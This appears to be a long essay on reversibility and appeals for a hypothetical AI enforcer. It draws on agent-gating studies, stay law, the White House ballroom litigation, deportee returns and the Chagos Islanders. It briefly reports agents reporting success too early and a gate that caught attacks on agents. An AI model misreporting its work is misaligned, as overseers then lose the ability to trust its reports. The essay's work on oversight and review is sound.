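An action counts as restorable only if the earlier state is fully recorded, the agent can restore it without help, and no outsider has seen the change or acted on it. A program called a gate checks each action before the agent carries it out. By default, it asks a person to approve anything in classes R2 to R4 and leaves the agent's existing permissions in force for the rest. It treats any action it does not recognise as irreversible.

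These classes are stricter than the reversibility requirement would be. Demolishing a laboratory would normally belong in R4, but sealing one would probably belong in R3, which includes changes to access and to the physical state of things, so an AI enforcer under this policy would have to ask a person before locking a door. Publicly accusing the staff of making a plague would be in R4, because people who read the accusation can't be made to forget it. To keep the seal fully reversible, the enforcer would have to tell only the staff and the reviewer why it had sealed the building.

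Waghmare and Sufi also tested whether undoing an action restores what was there. In one test, an agent edited a document and someone else then edited a different paragraph. Restoring a saved copy of the original removed the agent's mistake but also erased the other person's work. Comparing the versions and removing only the agent's change preserved the later work. When both edits affected the same line, this method left the file unchanged for a person to sort out.

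A database test had a similar result. An agent created a table, someone else added a row, and deleting the table returned the database to exactly its original state but destroyed the new row. Restoring the settlement could likewise destroy crops that the neighbours had planted there before the residents came home. A reviewer who checked only whether the land looked as it had before the move would count the loss of the crops as a success.

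Other tests found that an undo command may work in one setting and fail in another. The standard way to undo a saved change in Git, a program for tracking versions of code, worked in ordinary cases but lost some of the information about an unfinished merge, which combines two people's changes. Reopening a closed browser tab restored unsaved text from a simple form in the tested versions of Chromium and Firefox, but not in Safari, and it failed in all three browsers for a more elaborate text editor. These were small tests of cases that Waghmare and Sufi chose to probe particular claims, so they do not show how often undoing fails in general.

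People may also disagree about which class an action belongs in. When Sufi reviewed a sample of the classifications with help from an AI, 75 of his 148 ratings matched the existing ones and 67 were more cautious. He was one reviewer, not an independent panel, so the comparison is weak evidence of which ratings were right. But if people cannot easily agree on whether closing a browser tab is reversible, an enforcer and the people it acts against will probably disagree about many other actions.

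Asking permission also takes up people's time. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 1,209 recorded runs of ordinary office and customer service tasks. Their gate would have asked for approval 1,904 times, compared with 1,895 for a simple rule of asking before every change. In a selected group of 29 successful attacks on agents, the gate would have paused the relevant action in all 29, and the simple rule in 18. The gate did better only because it treated web pages the agent had read as a possible route for leaking data. Waghmare and Sufi do not claim that the gate has reduced harm in real use.

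In the theoretical paper *Revisable by Design*, Zhai, Li and Wang (2026) consider a user who changes the instructions while an agent is working. They divide actions into those that change nothing, those with an exact inverse, those the agent can only compensate for, and irreversible ones, which it can't even compensate for. If a new instruction conflicts with an earlier compensable action, some loss is unavoidable. If it conflicts with an irreversible one, the agent can't fully carry out the new instruction. Zhai and colleagues summarise this by saying that an agent's flexibility "is bounded by its reversibility", and better planning can't change these limits once the agent has acted.

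A reviewer's ruling is much like a changed instruction. The theory suggests that a more intelligent enforcer would be no better able to obey a ruling it had already made impossible to carry out. Before it acted, its designers would have to give it ways to undo its measures.

Zhai and colleagues also give a rule for how far back to go. The agent finds the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new instruction, returns to the point just before it, and keeps all the work done up to then. They prove that this minimises compensation and wasted work, assuming that neither decreases as the agent goes further back.

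Suppose the reviewer rules that the first nine orders to move people out of the settlement were lawful and the other sixteen were not. Cancelling only the last order would leave the school closed, but cancelling every order from the tenth on would bring back 800 people and raise the population to 1,550, which is enough to reopen it. Unlike restoring a file in software, this works only if the 800 are still willing to return.

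Zhai and colleagues tested the rule in 1,008 runs of simulated tasks such as planning an event. An agent that followed it scored 3.07 out of 5 for meeting the revised instructions, compared with 3.17 for one that undid everything and started again, a difference too small to be reliable. The agent that followed the rule discarded an average of 0.78 completed steps per run, compared with 11.41 for the one that started again. The tools were simulated, so the test did not involve recalling real emails or cancelling real bookings.

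Labels can also make people more confident than they should be. Yang, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Task-State Governance*, built an interface that marks each of an agent's actions as reversible, compensatable or irreversible, and offers only the recovery options that the applications support. A separate program checks the results, because agents often report success too early. In a study with 37 participants, people trusted this interface more than a conversational one and felt more in control of recovery, although the agent's actions had the same outcomes under both.

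Officials who approve an AI enforcer's measures might relax when a proposal to seal a laboratory is labeled "reversible". That trust is reasonable if the label is accurate. Before relying on it, they could seal one of their own laboratories for 30 days, reopen it and see whether the cultures still grow.

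## Stopping the action while the appeal is heard

Even an enforcer whose seals work may decide that a particular laboratory must be demolished tomorrow. The owners then need someone who can order a *stay*, which suspends the decision until the appeal is over without settling who is right.

In the US Supreme Court case *Nken v. Holder* (2009), Chief Justice John Roberts explained why courts need this power. The government wanted to deport Jean Marc Nken to Cameroon while he was still appealing. Judges need time to decide well, and without stays they would have to choose between a rushed decision and one that came too late to help. But a stay also holds up the ordinary work of government, so nobody is entitled to one, even to prevent irreparable harm.

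An American court that receives a request for a stay considers four questions:

1. Has the applicant made a strong showing that the appeal is likely to succeed?
2. Will the applicant suffer irreparable harm without a stay?
3. Will a stay substantially injure the other parties?
4. Where does the public interest lie?

The first two factors matter most, and the applicant must show more than a bare possibility on each. When the opponent is the government, the last two factors merge. The Supreme Court thought that deportation alone was not irreparable, since people who won their appeals could return. It sent Nken's request back to the lower court to weigh under these factors.

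Roberts also distinguished a stay from an injunction, which orders someone to do something or refrain from it. A stay temporarily removes a decision's legal force, and officials stop because they need a valid decision before they can act. An AI enforcer that acts on its own finding might be able to act without a valid decision. Suspending the finding would stop the demolition only if the enforcer's builders had made it check, immediately before any irreversible act, that no reviewer had told it to wait.

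### Weighing two possible mistakes

The four questions come without weights. In 1978 the law professor John Leubsdorf proposed that a judge who has to act before knowing who is right should try to minimise the expected irreparable loss of rights. In 1986 Richard Posner, a federal appeal judge, put this idea into a formula while deciding a dispute between a maker of surgical staplers and its distributor. Both men were writing about injunctions before trial, but the reasoning also fits stays. A reviewer should grant the stay if

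p × L > (1 − p) × W

Here p is the chance that the appeal succeeds, L is the irreparable loss the appellant would suffer without a stay, and W is the harm from waiting if the appeal fails. The left side is the expected harm from wrongly refusing a stay, and the right side is the expected harm from wrongly granting one. Posner offered the formula as a summary of the traditional test. His colleague Luther Swygert dissented, objecting to reducing a judgment about fairness to mathematics.

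In the laboratory case, p is 0.2 and L is 100, so the left side is 20. If the enforcer can only demolish the building or leave it running, the right side is 0.8 × 40 = 32, so the reviewer refuses the stay.

If the enforcer can seal the building, the loss from waiting is only 7 units, including 3 for the seal itself, and the reviewer stays the demolition. The staff then need a chance of success above only about 8 percent to get a stay, compared with about 29 percent without a seal.

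A judge who applied the first of the four questions strictly would refuse the stay in both versions, because a one-in-five chance of winning is hardly a strong showing. American courts disagree about how far a grave loss can make up for a weak chance of winning. The formula supports the more flexible courts, at least where delay does little harm.

This calculation assumes that the reviewer is always right, so that the chance of winning equals the chance of being innocent. If the reviewer instead erred 5 percent of the time, 19 innocent laboratories and 4 guilty ones would win out of every 100. A judge who put this 0.23 chance of winning into the formula would find the stay more attractive than before, even though each guilty laboratory's win is a mistake that does 500 units of harm. As the earlier calculation showed, sealing does more harm than immediate demolition when the reviewer is this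 unreliable. The judge should therefore use the chance that the appeal deserves to succeed, and consider separately how far to trust the final ruling.

The judge also needs an estimate of p. If the enforcer reported a 0.98 chance of guilt, the left side would be 0.02 × 100 = 2 and the right side 7.9, so a reviewer who accepted that estimate would refuse the stay. The reviewer can check the estimate against past cases. If the reviewer had overturned 15 of the enforcer's last 100 findings made with the same confidence, a better starting figure for p would be 0.15. The left side would then be 15 and the right side 7.25, which would favor a stay.

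### When filing is enough

In some legal systems, an appeal has *suspensive effect*, which means that filing it stops the action and the appellant doesn't have to argue for a stay. American immigration law once worked this way for most deportations. Until 1996, courts could not review a deportation once the person had left the country, so the law let most people stay until the court had ruled. Congress then repealed both rules, as the Supreme Court recounts. Courts could now continue with an appeal after a deportation, but the appellant had to ask for a stay. This change is reasonable only if people can still benefit from winning their appeals after they are deported. The old combination of rules makes more sense for an action like demolishing a building, which a successful appeal can't undo.

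The European Court of Human Rights requires some appeals to have suspensive effect, meaning that the authorities must wait for the outcome before acting. The European Convention on Human Rights gives people a right to an effective remedy, and the judges have had to decide whether a remedy that comes after a deportation is effective. In *Čonka v. Belgium* (2002), police in Ghent summoned a family of Slovak Roma on the pretext of completing their asylum papers, detained them and put them on a plane to Slovakia within days. The family could have asked Belgium's highest administrative court for an urgent stay, but officials did not have to wait for its decision. The judges held that a remedy must be able to prevent acts whose effects may be irreversible. They added that courts with discretion over stays will sometimes refuse them wrongly, and that winning the case later may then be too late.

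*Gebremedhin v. France* (2007) concerned an Eritrean asylum seeker whom officials had stopped at a Paris airport. The court ruled that a person with a serious claim that they would face torture or similar treatment if deported must have an appeal that automatically suspends the deportation. In *De Souza Ribeiro v. France* (2012), officials in French Guiana deported a young Brazilian man, who had lived there since childhood, less than an hour after his lawyer had applied to a court. The judges said that claims about family life do not require automatic suspension, but that France had still violated the Convention because nobody could have examined the case seriously in that time. In 2016 the court limited *Čonka*, holding that people who object to a collective expulsion get automatic suspension only if they also face a risk of death or ill-treatment.

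By these standards, the residents of the settlement would probably not get automatic suspension, but the enforcer would have to leave a judge enough time to consider their case. An enforcer that moved them within minutes would repeat the French officials' mistake. The laboratory's owners would have a weaker claim because only property and work are at stake. The court distinguishes cases more by the gravity of the harm than by its permanence, so permanent losses less grave than death or torture get the least protection.

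Automatic suspension lets guilty people delay enforcement with hopeless appeals. Suppose every appeal led the enforcer to seal the laboratory instead of demolishing it. For 100 laboratories, sealing would cause 300 units of loss and the 80 guilty ones would do 400 units of harm, for a total of 700. Now suppose a judge rules on each request for suspension within an hour and refuses half of the guilty. The other 40 guilty laboratories add 40 × 8 = 320, since each causes 3 units of loss from sealing and 5 of harm. If the judge also wrongly refuses 2 of the 20 innocent ones, their loss adds 200 and sealing the other 18 adds 54. The total is then 574, which is lower than under automatic suspension. If the judge wrongly refuses 4, the total is 768, which is higher. These totals again assume that the reviewer later decides every appeal correctly.

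An enforcer could combine the two systems. Filing an appeal would suspend any irreversible act for a few days while the reviewer decides whether to extend the suspension. American appeals courts do something similar when they issue an *administrative stay*, a short pause that gives the judges time to read the filings.

### Orders between states

The International Court of Justice can order *provisional measures* to protect the rights of either state until it decides a case. For years it was unclear whether states had to obey them. Arizona sentenced two German brothers, Karl and Walter LaGrand, to death without telling them, as a treaty required, that they could contact the German consulate. It executed Karl in February 1999. Germany applied to the Court the day before Walter's execution, and the next day the Court told the United States to take all measures at its disposal to keep him alive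 until it ruled. The US government's lawyer advised the Supreme Court that such an order was not binding, the Supreme Court declined to intervene, and Arizona executed Walter that day.

In 2001 the International Court of Justice held that its provisional measures, the orders it makes while a case is pending, bind states. It reasoned that it could not settle disputes if one side was free to destroy what the dispute was about before the judgment. Walter LaGrand, whose case raised the question, had already been executed by then. Before the first appeal, the people who set up an AI enforcer would need to settle whether such orders bind it, and test whether it actually stops when a reviewer orders it to.

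The Court is more reluctant to stop building work. Denmark planned a bridge across the Great Belt, a strait between the Baltic and the North Sea, and Finland complained that the tall drilling rigs its shipyards built would no longer fit underneath. In July 1991 the Court refused to halt construction, because the bridge would not block the strait before the end of 1994 and the Court expected to decide the case by then. But it warned that it might still order Denmark to change or dismantle the works, so Denmark would be building at its own risk. The two countries settled the next year, and Denmark paid Finland 90 million kroner.

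Letting someone build at their own risk avoids unnecessary delay. If the builder believes the court would order demolition, it also removes the advantage of hurrying. As with the power-line towers, though, this approach works for building but not for demolition.

### Whether stopping a government harms it

The formula includes an estimate of the harm from waiting, such as the 5 units of harm a guilty laboratory does while sealed. Governments, however, often argue that a court harms them simply by stopping them. Justice William Rehnquist wrote in 1977 that a state suffers irreparable injury whenever a court blocks a law its elected representatives have passed, and Roberts repeated the idea in 2012.

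In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court applied similar reasoning to an order by President Donald Trump that denied citizenship to some children born in the United States. Several judges had blocked the order nationwide. The Court ruled, six to three, that judges probably lacked the power to block it for people who had not sued, and that doing so caused the government irreparable harm. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting, wrote that the order was plainly unconstitutional and that a court does not harm a government by preventing it from doing what it has no right to do.

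Defenders of the Court's approach can point out that if a court blocks a lawful policy for two years of a four-year term, no later ruling can restore that time to the government or the people who voted for it. Justice Brett Kavanaugh argued in 2024 that in disputes over important new laws both sides often face serious harm, so judges can't avoid asking who is likely to win. The law professor Stephen Vladeck has objected since 2019 that if every order against a government causes irreparable harm, the government always satisfies that part of the test, however little harm the delay does. A narrow reading of *CASA* avoids this objection, because the case concerned judges who had exceeded their powers.

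An AI enforcer has a weaker claim than an elected government because it has no term of office that could run out. The communities that created it have an interest in prompt enforcement, but the estimates of what a guilty laboratory would do already include most of that interest. Suppose a reviewer added 30 units every time it halted the enforcer, as a penalty for interfering with its authority. The total for waiting under seal would rise from 7 units to 37, and the reviewer would refuse the stay although nobody was in greater danger.

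### The East Wing of the White House

A recent American case tested most of these ideas. On 31 July 2025 the White House announced that it would replace its East Wing with a 90,000-square-foot ballroom, paid for by private donors. The National Park Service, which looks after the grounds, concluded in August that the ballroom would permanently harm the historic site. It still found no "significant" impact, partly because officials would photograph the old wing and store some of its materials. The Park Service did not publish either finding.

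Demolition of the old wing began in October without notice. The appeal judges Millett and Garcia (2026) wrote in *National Trust for Historic Preservation v. National Park Service* that the whole wing was gone within three days, although the Supreme Court later gave December as the date the government finished. The National Trust for Historic Preservation, a nonprofit chartered by Congress, asked the Park Service to pause, received no reply, and sued in December. Even a rule that suspended work when someone sued would not have saved the old wing, because nobody outside the government had time to sue. The Trust therefore tried to stop the new building.

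It relied on a 1912 law that forbids building on federal parkland in the capital without "express authority of Congress". The government answered that another law let the President make improvements to the Executive Residence, and that Congress had already authorised the Park Service to spend donations.

The district judge, Richard Leon, refused an emergency order in December. Work above ground would not start until April at the earliest, and the government's lawyers had told him that nothing irreversible would happen underground in the meantime. Like the court in the Great Belt case, he warned the builders, saying that if the underground work dictated the size of the ballroom, the government should be ready to take it down.

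In February Leon again refused to stop the project. The Trust had sued under a law that covers only federal agencies, and the government said that the President's household office, which is probably not an agency, was running the project. Klein reported in *Judge lets White House ballroom project continue* that Leon suggested the Trust could try a different legal claim. The Trust did so. The government then argued that the Park Service had its own authority to build, though it had won in February partly by saying that the Park Service had no such role. On 31 March Leon banned further work on the ballroom, except for safety and security.

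| Date in 2026 | What the judges did |
|---|---|
| 31 March | Leon bans the work but suspends his order for 14 days |
| 11 April | The appeal court extends the suspension by a week and asks Leon to clarify the ban |
| 16 April | Leon limits the ban to work above ground and suspends it until 23 April |
| 17 April | The appeal court suspends the ban while it considers the case |
| 7 August | The appeal court upholds the ban by two votes to one but suspends it for another 14 days |
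| 21 August | Roberts suspends it until further notice |
| 31 August | The Supreme Court suspends it, by five votes to four, until it has dealt with the government's petition |

The suspensions followed one another without a gap, so the ban never took effect in those five months. In Nken's case, a stay would have kept the government from acting, but here each stay suspended a judge's order against the government and so let the government continue. Several were routine pauses to give another court time to think. Such pauses are harmless when nothing changes in the meantime, but here construction continued. A system for an AI enforcer could avoid this by requiring every temporary order to halt whichever act would be hardest to undo, unless the reviewer gave reasons for doing otherwise.

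In August, Millett and Garcia found that the harm from a finished ballroom would be irreparable, since the Park Service itself had called it permanent. The government had not offered to remove the building if it lost, and argued that the finished ballroom would have to stay for security reasons. The judges recalled an earlier case in which a power company and officials avoided an injunction by saying they could remove transmission towers if a court later found them unlawful, then opposed removing them as wasteful. At the hearing, the government's lawyer agreed that no court could stop the ballroom even if the project was entirely lawless, and that this had been true from the first day. The judges rejected that claim outright.

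The government had a more substantial case on security. It planned a military installation under the ballroom, and the Secretary of the Army said the building's height and mass were crucial to shielding it, since engineers would otherwise have to dig impractically deep. The Secret Service said that each day of delay left the President's home less secure, and that the ballroom would replace the tents and outside venues where presidents now hold large events. Other officials warned that a long building period would help foreign spies and that a half-finished structure might become unsafe. Judge Neomi Rao, who dissented in August, thought that judges should defer to this evidence and that the construction site was dangerous regardless of how it came to exist.

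Millett and Garcia replied that Leon's order allowed the underground work and a protective cover over it, and that the government must have planned for about two years of open construction anyway. They noted that the government had earlier described the underground work as independent of the ballroom, and called the two inseparable only after Leon's ban. That change is a fair reason for suspicion, but it does not show that the later account was false. Rao thought the government had good reason to limit what it disclosed about the President's security.

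The final August order rested mainly on *standing*, the rule that only someone with a concrete injury of their own may sue in an American federal court. The Trust relied on one member, Alison Hoagland, an architectural historian who walks past the White House about once a month and said the ballroom would spoil her enjoyment and study of it. In *National Park Service v. National Trust for Historic Preservation* (2026), five Supreme Court justices held that this was probably not enough. The Court had repeatedly ruled that distress at what someone else does is not a concrete injury. If it were, almost anyone could challenge almost any government project. People who had won earlier environmental cases had lost more than a view, because pollution had stopped them from fishing and swimming in a river. Hoagland's expertise did not help, because a strong interest in a subject does not give someone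 standing.

Roberts, writing for the four dissenters, thought the ballroom was likely unlawful and that Hoagland could sue. The Court had earlier accepted that wanting to see a particular animal species could support a lawsuit. Roberts argued that people enjoy a river by swimming in it, but enjoy a historic building mainly by looking at it. The Dorf on Law blog post *Standing Doctrine in Environmental Cases Was Always Too Strict* (2026) agrees with him about the precedents. The majority has a point that some limit is necessary, but the dissent would require documented and regular use of one building, which would not let everyone who disliked the project sue.

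The standing rule would not stop the laboratory's owners or the settlement's residents from asking for a stay, because they would lose their own property and homes, but it could stop other people. If the growers gave in and let the enforcer destroy their crop, farmers elsewhere who hoped to plant it might have no injury that a court would recognise. An irreversible loss that affects many people slightly can leave all of them without the right to appeal. A system for an AI enforcer could address this by appointing someone to speak for them.

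The majority gave two reasons for finding that the ban would cause the government irreparable harm. Citing *CASA*, it said that Leon had probably exceeded his powers, since the Trust had no right to sue. It also accepted the security evidence and thought one member's distaste weighed little against it. The Supreme Court expressly did not decide whether the ballroom was legal.

The appeal court and the Supreme Court both let their view of the law affect how they weighed the harm. In the appeal court, Millett and Garcia gave the government's interests less weight because the government probably had no authority to build. The Supreme Court majority gave those interests more weight because the Trust probably had no right to sue. In both courts, the side more likely to win benefited both on the first question of the test and when the judges weighed the harm. A reviewer using Leubsdorf's formula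 would count the merits only in the probability term, p, and estimate the losses separately.

The Trust's strongest argument was about timing. In a brief quoted in WXXI News' *Supreme Court allows Trump's ballroom construction to continue* (2026), it accused the government of trying to "outrun judicial review" by speeding up construction, and said a stay would in effect end the case. According to AP's *Supreme Court lets White House continue construction on Trump’s $400 million ballroom*, crews are working 20 hours a day. The majority did not directly answer the Trust's timing argument.

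The government could reply that the large hole beside the President's home gave it good reason to hurry, and that a court had suspended the ban at every stage. The Trust also lost time because its first claim did not fit the case. But the government's statements contributed to both early refusals, and Millett and Garcia observed that it never asked the courts to move faster, which was odd if delay was so dangerous. A builder can therefore benefit from delay without breaking any order or intending to escape review.

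The case is not over. In its *Statement on U.S. Supreme Court Decision*, the National Trust for Historic Preservation urges the justices to consider the government's petition quickly. The Court's rules normally give the government 90 days from the appeal court's judgment to file one, so it has until 5 November. AP reports that the ballroom's frame should be complete in November, much of the outside by April, and the whole project in August 2028. If the justices take the case, they may well rule after the outside walls are up. If they refuse it, the stay ends automatically and Leon's ban takes effect for the first time, by which time the frame will probably be up.

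## Bringing people back after a wrongful relocation

Moving people looks easier to undo than building a ballroom, since they can be flown back. The Supreme Court relied on this idea in *Nken* to hold that deportation alone is not irreparable. It said that a 1996 change lets appeals continue from abroad, and that people who win can get "effective relief" because the government can help them return and restore their former immigration status. For the second point, the Court cited a page of the government's brief.

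### The claim in the government's brief

The government's lawyers had written, without citing a source, that the government brought successful appellants back "by policy and practice". Immigration lawyers knew of clients who had won and were still stuck abroad, so several advocacy groups sued for government records under the Freedom of Information Act. In February 2012 a federal judge, Jed Rakoff, ordered officials to release the emails behind the claim.

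In April the U.S. Department of Justice (2012) wrote to the Supreme Court to correct the brief. No statute had covered returns, and the government had no established procedure for them. Officials had handled a small number of cases individually. They would probably not bring back someone whose presence at further hearings was unnecessary, and those who did return paid their own fares. Someone detained before deportation could be detained again on return. The department conceded that its lawyers had suggested a more formal process than existed, and that it was not confident its efforts to return people had been consistently effective.

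The department still thought the Court had been correct, because people who win after deportation *can* receive effective relief. That is true if even one person has come back, but a judge deciding whether to grant a stay needs to know how often people do, and the letter gave no figure. The department asked the Court to take no action, and the Court left its opinion unchanged. Nken never had to rely on the return process, because the government agreed not to deport him while his appeal continued.

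Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that carries out deportations, had meanwhile adopted a written policy of helping people return, barring "extraordinary circumstances", if a court's ruling restored their lawful permanent residence or if further hearings required their presence. Asylum seekers like Nken had no guarantee of this help, since ICE would decide whether their hearings required them to be present.

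Two years later, *Victory Denied* (Luo and McMahon, 2014) described what happened to people who tried to return. Luo and McMahon wrote it for a New York University law clinic that had represented the groups in the records suit, so it is partly advocacy, but it draws on court files and government emails. Its most detailed case is that of Jo Desire, who moved from Haiti to the United States at 14 and served in Vietnam. The government deported him in 2006 over a drug conviction. An appeal court cancelled the order in 2007, but Desire could not afford a plane ticket and officials would not buy him one. The immigration court then shelved his case because he was not there.

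In 2013 appeal judges asked the government whether Desire could argue his case from Haiti. Instead of answering, the government dropped the case against him. He had waited six years to return, which took just over a week to carry out, and he was flown back on a government plane that October.

Other people had money but were held up over their papers. Airline staff refused to let one man board because they did not recognise his official travel letter. Border officials told another, whom Luo and McMahon call Edward, that he needed a new Mexican passport. He travelled thousands of miles to his birthplace but failed to get one. When he returned to the border, officials told him he had not needed it.

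Some people could not continue their cases from abroad. Gideon Idowu, a linguist who had worked for the FBI, feared the criminals he had helped investigate in Nigeria. An immigration judge reopened his case after his deportation, then closed it again because the judge had no power to order his return. In another case, government lawyers argued that a man's claim for protection from deportation to Mexico was moot because he was already there.

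Most of the people in the report eventually returned, usually because a lawyer kept pressing officials. Luo and McMahon collected their cases from such lawyers, so the cases show how returns go wrong but not how often. The report also cites a study of 1,646 deportation appeals, in which judges had refused a stay in about half of those that later succeeded. Even a modest rate of failed returns would affect a substantial share of the people who won their appeals.

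### Court orders and actual returns

The people in *Victory Denied* mostly faced indifferent officials. In several cases since 2025, the government has actively resisted bringing people back.

In March 2025 the US government deported Kilmar Abrego Garcia from Maryland to a prison in El Salvador, the one country to which an immigration judge had forbidden his deportation. An official admitted the mistake, but the government argued that American courts could not order the release of someone in another country's custody or tell the President how to negotiate. In *Noem v. Abrego Garcia* that April, the Supreme Court held that a judge could require the government to "facilitate" his release and to handle his case as if the deportation had not happened. But it sent back the judge's instruction to "effectuate" his return because that might have intruded on the President's control of foreign affairs.

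The U.S. government took "facilitate" to mean removing obstacles on the American side, such as letting Abrego Garcia in if El Salvador released him. El Salvador's president said he would not send Abrego Garcia back. Abrego Garcia returned in June because the Justice Department had charged him with illegally transporting migrants and presented El Salvador with an arrest warrant. He pleaded not guilty. El Salvador may have been more willing to hand him over for trial than to free him, but his return suggests the U.S. government could have brought him back earlier if it had wanted to.

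A Guatemalan man known in court papers as O.C.G. came back more directly. A judge had barred his deportation to Guatemala, so US officials sent him to Mexico, which sent him on to Guatemala, where he went into hiding. In May 2025 federal judge Brian Murphy ordered the US government to facilitate his return, and he flew back within two weeks. No foreign government was holding him, so the United States only had to arrange his journey and let him in. His case also shows that the country receiving a deported person may send them on to a more dangerous one.

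The law on deporting people to countries where they have no ties is unsettled. In September 2026 an appeals court ruled that officials must first give people a real chance to object, according to CBS News' *Appeals court rejects Trump's third-country deportation policy*. On 29 September the Supreme Court let these deportations resume for now and agreed to decide whether they are legal, Law360's *Justices Allow Third-Country Removals To Resume, For Now* reported.

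The largest dispute began on 15 March 2025, when the US government flew more than 200 Venezuelans to CECOT, a high-security prison in El Salvador. It deported 137 of them without notice or a hearing, as alleged members of the gang Tren de Aragua, under the Alien Enemies Act, a wartime law from 1798. Judge James Boasberg ordered the government to turn the planes round, but they flew on. The government later argued that his spoken order did not bind it, and that the men had already left American territory.

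In July 2025 El Salvador sent the men to Venezuela in a prisoner exchange, which got them out of prison but took them further from an American court. Boasberg ruled in December that the government had denied them due process, and on 12 February 2026 he ordered it to help them return. According to NPR's *Federal judge orders return of Venezuelan migrants deported to El Salvador* (2026), the order covers only men who have since reached countries other than Venezuela. The government must fly them back or admit them at the border, while those still in Venezuela may argue their cases from there. Boasberg expected few to accept, and officials would probably detain anyone who did, because they would be back in the position they were in before the flights.

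The government says it removed dangerous men under proper legal authority, although CBS News found that most had no apparent criminal record. Colorado Politics' *James Boasberg orders Trump to return over 100 Venezuelans* (2026) reported that the government has also argued that circumstances changed in January, when American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Boasberg replied to the government's broader argument that if it had no duty to repair the wrong, it could remove anyone without a hearing and then rely on their being abroad.

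The government appealed. *Appeals court appears divided in case over Venezuelan migrants* (Kunzelman, 2026) reported that at the hearing on 25 September, two of the three judges seemed to doubt that the men had a right to return to challenge their deportations. CBS News' *Appeals court shuts down criminal contempt probe over deportation flights* reported that an April ruling had ended, by two votes to one, Boasberg's inquiry into who had disobeyed his order to turn the planes round. The majority held that the inquiry intruded on the President's decisions about national security. The full appeal court then heard the case again, and Law360's *DC Circ. Weighs Limits On Boasberg's Contempt Inquiry* reported a Justice Department official's argument that Boasberg should refer the former Homeland Security Secretary, Kristi Noem, for contempt and move on. Eighteen months after the flights, the courts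 had not settled whether the men had a right to return or whether the inquiry could continue.

A serious argument for judicial restraint is that a court cannot negotiate with El Salvador, and a judge who tried to direct the negotiations might make a return less likely. These limits are also a reason to hear people before the plane leaves, when a judge needs only the cooperation of the officials in the courtroom.

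### The Chagos Islanders

Deportees who had homes in the United States left behind towns that carried on without them, but the Chagos Islanders lost their whole community. In 1965 Britain separated the Chagos Islands, in the Indian Ocean, from its colony of Mauritius so that the United States could have a military base on them. Britain then removed the entire population, probably between 1,400 and 1,700 people, mostly to Mauritius and the Seychelles. No islander has lived on the Chagos Islands since 1973.

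The official records misdescribed these people from the start. Many families had lived on the islands for generations, but British officials presented the residents as temporary plantation workers because they feared that a permanent population would bring duties to the United Nations. *R (Mandarin) v Commissioner for the British Indian Ocean Territory* (Supreme Court of the British Indian Ocean Territory, 2026) quotes an official who wrote in 1966 that there would be "no indigenous population except seagulls". An AI enforcer could unintentionally misclassify residents in the same way if it used old employment or land records to decide who belonged in the settlement. Those residents would then have to prove that the settlement had been their home before they could ask for it back.

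In 1982 Britain paid £4 million into a trust for the islanders. Many signed or put their thumbprints on forms giving up further claims, and some later said they had not understood the forms. The money helped people living in poverty in Mauritius but did nothing to make the islands habitable again.

In 2000 an English court held that the 1971 law keeping the islanders out was unlawful. The government accepted the ruling and gave them the right to live on the outer islands, but not on Diego Garcia, the site of the base. Nobody had resettled the outer islands by 2004, when ministers removed the right by an order in the Queen's name, without a vote in Parliament. The coconut plantations that the islands had depended on no longer operated, and the buildings were derelict. A study for the government had concluded that people could live there in the short term but that supporting them for longer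 would be prohibitively expensive.

The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, upheld that order by three votes to two in 2008. Lord Hoffmann, in the majority, thought the right to return was worth little in practice, because the islanders understandably did not want to live like castaways and nobody had promised to pay for anything better. He also gave weight to the government's concerns about defence and cost. Lord Bingham, dissenting, replied that if the right had little practical value, the government had even less reason to remove it. Bingham seems right, since islanders who kept the right might later have found the money to resettle. But Hoffmann's point about resettlement is hard to answer, because the islanders' court victory in 2000 had allowed them to return without giving them the means to live there.

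Later documents cast doubt on the study, but in 2016 the Supreme Court, which had replaced the House of Lords, refused to reopen the case, with two justices dissenting. In a 2019 advisory opinion, the International Court of Justice concluded that Britain had separated the islands from Mauritius unlawfully and should end its administration of them as rapidly as possible. The opinion was not binding, and the Court left resettlement to the UN General Assembly.

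In May 2025 Britain signed a treaty recognising Mauritius as sovereign over the Chagos Islands. The treaty would keep the base for 99 years and let Mauritius resettle people on the islands other than Diego Garcia, but Britain has not ratified it. *What to know about the deal by Britain to surrender the Chagos* (Melley, 2026) reports that President Trump calls it a terrible deal and that Britain's defence secretary said in September 2026 that it can't go ahead without American support. *Mauritius and UK Set Year-End Chagos Plan* (The Rio Times, 2026) reports that on 4 November the British and Mauritian prime ministers agreed only to work on a shared plan by the end of the year. The islanders' return therefore depends on the British, Mauritian and American governments rather than on one of their own.

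Four islanders tried to return without waiting, landing without permits on Ile du Coin, one of the outer islands, on 16 February 2026. Officials ordered them to leave two days later. The territory's Supreme Court stopped the removal the next day, and on 31 March it cancelled the removal notices and declared the 2004 ban on living there unlawful. On 12 November the territory's appeal court reversed that decision and restored the notices. According to allAfrica's *Revers cinglant pour Mandarin et ses compagnons, les avis d'expulsion rétablis* (2026), the appeal court held that only courts in Britain could rule on the ban, and that officials had followed the proper procedure. Mauritius and an islanders' group are planning a visit in 2027, and the group's leader wants people born on the islands to have priority because many are old.

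The four lost their case, but a judge had protected them within three days of their landing with a single order telling officials to wait. Half a century of lawsuits, payments and diplomacy has not returned the rest of the islanders.

### Returning the settlement

Suppose the enforcer moves all 2,000 residents of the settlement, and the reviewer later rules that the enforcer misread the boundary. To go home, each resident needs land that nobody else has occupied, papers showing who they are and that they may return, money for the journey and a house, and consent from any community that holds them or lies on the route. The ruling must also come while they are still alive and able to travel.

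Any one of these can be missing. As an invented example, suppose nine out of ten of the 2,000 residents have each of the five, and that lacking one does not make a person more likely to lack another. Then about 59% (0.9⁵), or roughly 1,180 people, would have all five. The school needs 1,200 residents to reopen, so it would stay closed even if everyone who could return did. In practice the obstacles would probably overlap, since people without money often lack papers too. If the same tenth of the residents lacked everything, 1,800 could go home.

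The rate at which wrongly moved residents fail to get home also affects whether the reviewer should have stopped the move. Suppose the residents have a 0.2 chance of being right, and a delay would do their neighbours 5 units of harm if the residents are wrong. A temporary absence would do the residents 10 units of harm, and losing the settlement for good would do them 100. If every wrongly moved resident gets home, the expected harm is 0.2 × 10 = 2 from refusing a delay and 0.8 × 5 = 4 from granting one, so the reviewer should let the move go ahead.

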